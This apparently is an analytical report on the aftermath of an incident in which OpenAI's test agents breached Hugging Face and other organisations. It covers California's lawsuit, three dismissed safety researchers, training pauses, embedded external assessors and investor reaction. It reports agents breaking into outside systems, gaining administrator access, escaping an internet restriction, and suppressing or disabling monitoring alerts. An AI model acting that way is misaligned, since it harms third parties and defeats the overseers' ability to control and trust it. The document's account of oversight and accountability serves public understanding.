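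The investigation was small, however. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three researchers had six days on site in total. They had far too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, which gives it a motive to stress such weaknesses, but the researchers themselves reported these. The investigation covered only the agents' behaviour in one incident, not OpenAI's other incidents or the managers who had set up the tests.

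There seem to have been many other incidents. *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô, reports California's claim that OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to the state but had publicly disclosed only 27. If both figures count the same kind of event, the public knew about roughly a third. IBTimes UK points out that the 80 are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks, and many may have been minor.

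### The inquiries and the lawsuit

Several authorities were investigating OpenAI by the autumn. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach in September. At the end of that month, an official confirmed that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that the FTC's inquiry had started before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the breach cannot have prompted it. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm its chatbot had allegedly done to children and adults, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

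California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed documents from OpenAI in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, or in October, according to IBTimes UK. He sued the company on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards, and that its testing is a public nuisance, which in California law means something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth before safety, and rejects the idea that it was an unforeseeable act by "rogue" machines.

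Both claims use general laws that are much older than modern AI. The reporting duties in SB 53 would probably have helped little with a break-in that injured nobody. So a regulator with only a narrow AI law can still hold a developer accountable for its conduct, but it has to argue in court about what old words such as "nuisance" cover.

California also alleges that OpenAI thwarted the investigation. According to the state, the company answered the subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew about. If that is right, the state had learned all it could by asking, and the lawsuit is partly meant to get the rest. OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem,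 had published technical and independent reports, and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI published a good deal about Hugging Face but may have withheld much about other matters. Companies often argue that a subpoena asks for too much, and only a judge who sees the documents can determine whether OpenAI did more than that.

Pusateri also objected that California was singling out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI developer has identified. Other developers' agents have also broken into outside systems, but that does not answer the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards, and a state with limited staff has to start with one developer. The OSHA press releases also singled out one employer at a time, and neighbouring employers improved.

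The most damaging number in the complaint came from OpenAI itself, so another developer's lawyers could conclude that it is safer not to count such incidents. Ramakrishnan warned about this effect of liability.

So far nobody at OpenAI has had to answer personally for the incidents. California's suit names the two OpenAI organisations and 100 "Does", placeholders for parties the state may identify later, who could include executives. Until the state names any, losses from the suit will fall on the company and its shareholders.

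The state also had something to lose by suing. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that California attracted $366 billion of venture capital for the industry in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. According to budget projections, this money is helping to turn the state's deficit into a surplus. California sued even though a government that depends so heavily on a few companies might be expected to go easy on them, but it asked a judge to change how OpenAI operates rather than shut it down.

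### Three dismissed researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He wrote that the company told him verbally that it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR. He said it did not specify what he had said or when, and gave him nothing in writing. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he added that "talking to METR was my job". He believes OpenAI actually dismissed him for repeatedly warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to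 outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. Wang warned that others who raised concerns could be next.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company denied the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details. OpenAI also said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, which included continuing to work with outside assessors.

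Outsiders cannot settle this dispute. An employer has legitimate reasons to keep personnel matters private, and somebody whose job is to talk to outside investigators could still share something he shouldn't. The researchers could also be sincere but wrong about the motive. But OpenAI could easily have given each of them a written reason, and it has not publicly explained why it did not.

The true motive affects the reporting of errors less than what other employees believe about it. If an engineer thinks there is even a 10% chance that speaking frankly with an outside investigator will end her career at OpenAI, she will probably say less, whatever the three researchers did. A clear public account of the rule they broke would have reassured her that she could avoid breaking it. Given only a general reference to sensitive information, she is safest avoiding outsiders.

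By contrast, no senior executive has visibly lost a post over the incidents. Altman was still chief executive on 1 December, when, as PTI's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports, he told an Amazon conference that AI progress would accelerate again in 2027. There may be good reasons for keeping executives in place, because the people who best understand a failure are often the ones who can correct it. Still, an ambitious manager at another AI company would learn from the affair that overseeing the tests was less risky for a career than helping outsiders examine them.

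### Pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI changed some of its practices. It called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments, tighter controls on agents and faster intervention when they misbehave. In August it announced that it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Finance.ua notes in *OpenAI заявила, что создала ИИ-стажера, способного самостоятельно проводить исследования* that other research continued.

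The effect on OpenAI's products was brief. On 1 September the company published an assessment of its new model, Astra. According to *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI classed this as a "Critical" capability, which required stronger safeguards under its own rules. It began releasing Astra to customers on 3 September, about six weeks after admitting responsibility for the Hugging Face incident.

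In late September OpenAI announced a wider pause, covering training, testing and other work in which its most capable models use tools. News outlets gave different causes. Some cited an incident on 20 September in which an agent got around a restriction on internet access, and others cited agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. A few days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

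The best evidence that OpenAI took more care is that it gave up sales by shelving a model that was almost ready. But by early December it had released a newer model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI may have corrected the fault or decided that other safeguards made the fault tolerable, and outsiders depend mostly on the company to tell them which.

Problems with supervision continued after the summer. Bonta noted that OpenAI reported in early October that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. This reflects poorly on the safeguards, but it is encouraging that OpenAI announced it while under investigation. About a month later, the company published research that found more capable models harder to supervise.

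### Assessors inside the company

Altman made the most ambitious promise on 12 September. Anthropic had just pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and he said OpenAI would do the same, giving evaluators "employee-like access". Such access would have reduced OpenAI's control over the record of its own conduct.

On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would take part. The company linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord. The table sets out what each assessor will do.

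| Assessor | Subject | Length | Important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | 4 months | OpenAI approves in advance the staff it may speak to freely |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not announced | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | 6 weeks | No published results on models used only inside OpenAI |
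| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Not announced | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's work concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Alignment tests check whether a model does what its developers intend.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's terms. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and keeps editorial control of its report. But OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on requests for more access and may ask it to remove confidential information before publication. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In return, it can disclose what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

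The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious restriction, because experimental models carried out the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found the same tendencies in another experimental model, it could tell the board committee but not the public. OpenAI can reasonably argue that publishing details about unreleased models would help competitors, and perhaps attackers. But it could protect those details and still let assessors publish whether an internal model had passed or failed.

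The rules about talking to staff matter just as much. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo Research, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says no assessor has access to Slack, where employees write to each other. An employee with bad news would therefore have to let OpenAI know she wanted to share it, a few weeks after three colleagues had lost their jobs over contact with outsiders.

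OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for such assessments and that it expects to deepen them. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Apollo has also won a useful protection. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not to remove a conclusion merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the organisation's right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the deal.

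In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but notes that none of the four assessments is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments, and that longer access would not change this. California says OpenAI failed to follow them. The assessors may therefore learn a lot about the models but little about the people who run them. All three dismissed researchers say the terms fall short of Altman's promise and would make it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

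### How customers and investors reacted

OpenAI's finances show little sign that customers punished it. The company's annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was reportedly above $40 billion in mid-August. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said it was close to $50 billion at the end of September, and that sales to businesses were growing twice as fast as before. So revenue rose in the two months when the public learned most about the attack. Axios, citing unnamed sources, had put the September figure near $70 billion, but Friar's statement suggests that was too high.

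Growth then stopped. The Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports in *OpenAI* (2026) that revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, almost 20% below OpenAI's internal forecast. It gives commercial reasons: users liked the September model but were lukewarm about GPT-6.2, and Anthropic had become stronger in tools for programmers. Some customers may have left over safety without saying so, and higher spending by others could hide their departure in the revenue total. But a boycott would more likely have begun in July than in October.

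This is what one would expect from the British study of financial penalties, since the victims were outsiders. Customers do not seem to have worried much about their own systems, and some may even have found OpenAI's models more appealing, because the skill that made the agents dangerous is also one that customers pay for. On the day of Altman's speech, Amazon and OpenAI announced that they would use a specialised OpenAI model to help companies find and fix weaknesses in their software.

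OpenAI is not publicly traded, so there is no daily share price to show how investors reacted to each disclosure. The company has postponed its listing until 2027, according to WPXI's *Anthropic begins trading in the biggest IPO on record*. Its valuation in private funding rounds rose from $852 billion in March to $1.25 trillion in the latest round. Bloomberg had reported in September that it was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος confirms that it lowered its target and raised less than planned. The incidents are only one of several possible reasons for this, because investors had become more cautious about the whole industry and OpenAI was losing much more money than Anthropic.

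Investors did react quickly to the news of flat revenue. Shares in SoftBank, a major backer of OpenAI, fell 7% in Tokyo.

They also have a hold over OpenAI that few others have, because it spends far more than it earns. Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a report that it will use up $45 billion this year and another $40 billion next year. It had more than $130 billion at the end of September, enough for about three years at that rate:

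130 ÷ 45 ≈ 2.9 years

OpenAI is not desperate for money, but it has promised to spend about $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade and will need outside funding to do so. A stock market listing would add to the pressure, since companies that sell shares to the American public must disclose their lawsuits and main risks. Whether investors use this leverage to demand safer testing depends on whether they think unsafe testing will cost them money.

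### Anthropic, Google and Meta

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic itself disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. But the tests went back to April, so the disclosure was not especially early. Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September, and Google and Meta have disclosed similar incidents.

Anthropic has had an easier autumn. California has not sued it over the breaches, and on 19 November its shares began trading in the largest stock market debut on record. It sold them for $83 each, above the range it had first announced, and they closed 17% higher that day. By early December they had dipped below $83 and then recovered to 45% above it. Its history of agents breaking into other companies evidently did not deter buyers, nor did a warning from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could soon release a swarm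 of agents able to take over the internet.

The evidence that a developer gets milder treatment by confessing first is thin. OpenAI's best-known attack involved hundreds of agents and a victim that went public on its own, and California complains as much about misleading assurances and withheld documents as about the break-ins. Anthropic had also called for the industry to slow down, which may have won it sympathy unrelated to the timing of its disclosures.

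Other critics made no such distinction. The FTC's inquiry covers several developers. Days before California sued, Public Citizen and other nonprofits brought a separate case against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, and asked for a halt to further AI development. Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* reports their argument that none of these companies can adequately control its systems. The case names Google but not Meta, although both had disclosed incidents. The companies are too few and differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate the effect of disclosing early.

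### Did blame cause the changes?

OpenAI had at least three reasons to pause training and isolate its tests. Its staff and managers may have been alarmed by what the agents did. California alleges that a swarm of the agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems, which would have threatened the company itself. Senators, state officials and the press were also demanding action. Each reason would lead to the same steps, so the steps are not evidence of which reason mattered most.

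OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible at almost the same time as the public did, so a response to the facts and a response to the publicity would have begun in the same week. Timing therefore does little to show which of the two prompted OpenAI to act. The September pause is a little more informative. If the incident of 20 September prompted the pause, OpenAI acted on something it had found itself, before any outsider complained. But by then it also knew how outsiders would react if they found out later.

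A better approach is to compare measures that protect OpenAI with measures that mainly help other people. Isolating a test protects OpenAI and everyone else. Telling a foreign government about a breach it has not noticed, publishing a full count of incidents, or letting assessors report on unreleased models does much less for OpenAI and may bring it lawsuits. On the available evidence, the company acted within weeks on measures that also protected it. But it took about three months to notify Australia, had reportedly published 27 of more than 80 cases, and kept control over what Transluce may say about internal models.

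That pattern suggests self-protection explains more of the change than a wish to satisfy the public. Still, blame probably helped produce the agreements with assessors. Altman made his promise at the height of the criticism, and ITPro concludes in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that political pressure forced the company to act. Anthropic's pledge probably mattered too, since Altman was responding to a rival that had just offered more than OpenAI had.

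The gap between the promise and the agreements is also easier to understand if OpenAI was responding to pressure rather than acting on conviction. Balesni recalls watching assessors bargain with OpenAI over small improvements in access in the week he left, after Altman had publicly promised far more. Legitimate security concerns could also explain some of the gap, because working out which secrets six visitors may see is harder than promising access in a public post.

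Transluce and OpenAI intend to begin a longer assessment, with broader access, early in 2027. By then the Hugging Face attack will be getting little attention, unless the lawsuit revives interest in it. If OpenAI grants the access while few people are watching, concern about safety will look like a better explanation for its cooperation than public pressure. Transluce has said it will publish the requests that OpenAI turns down.
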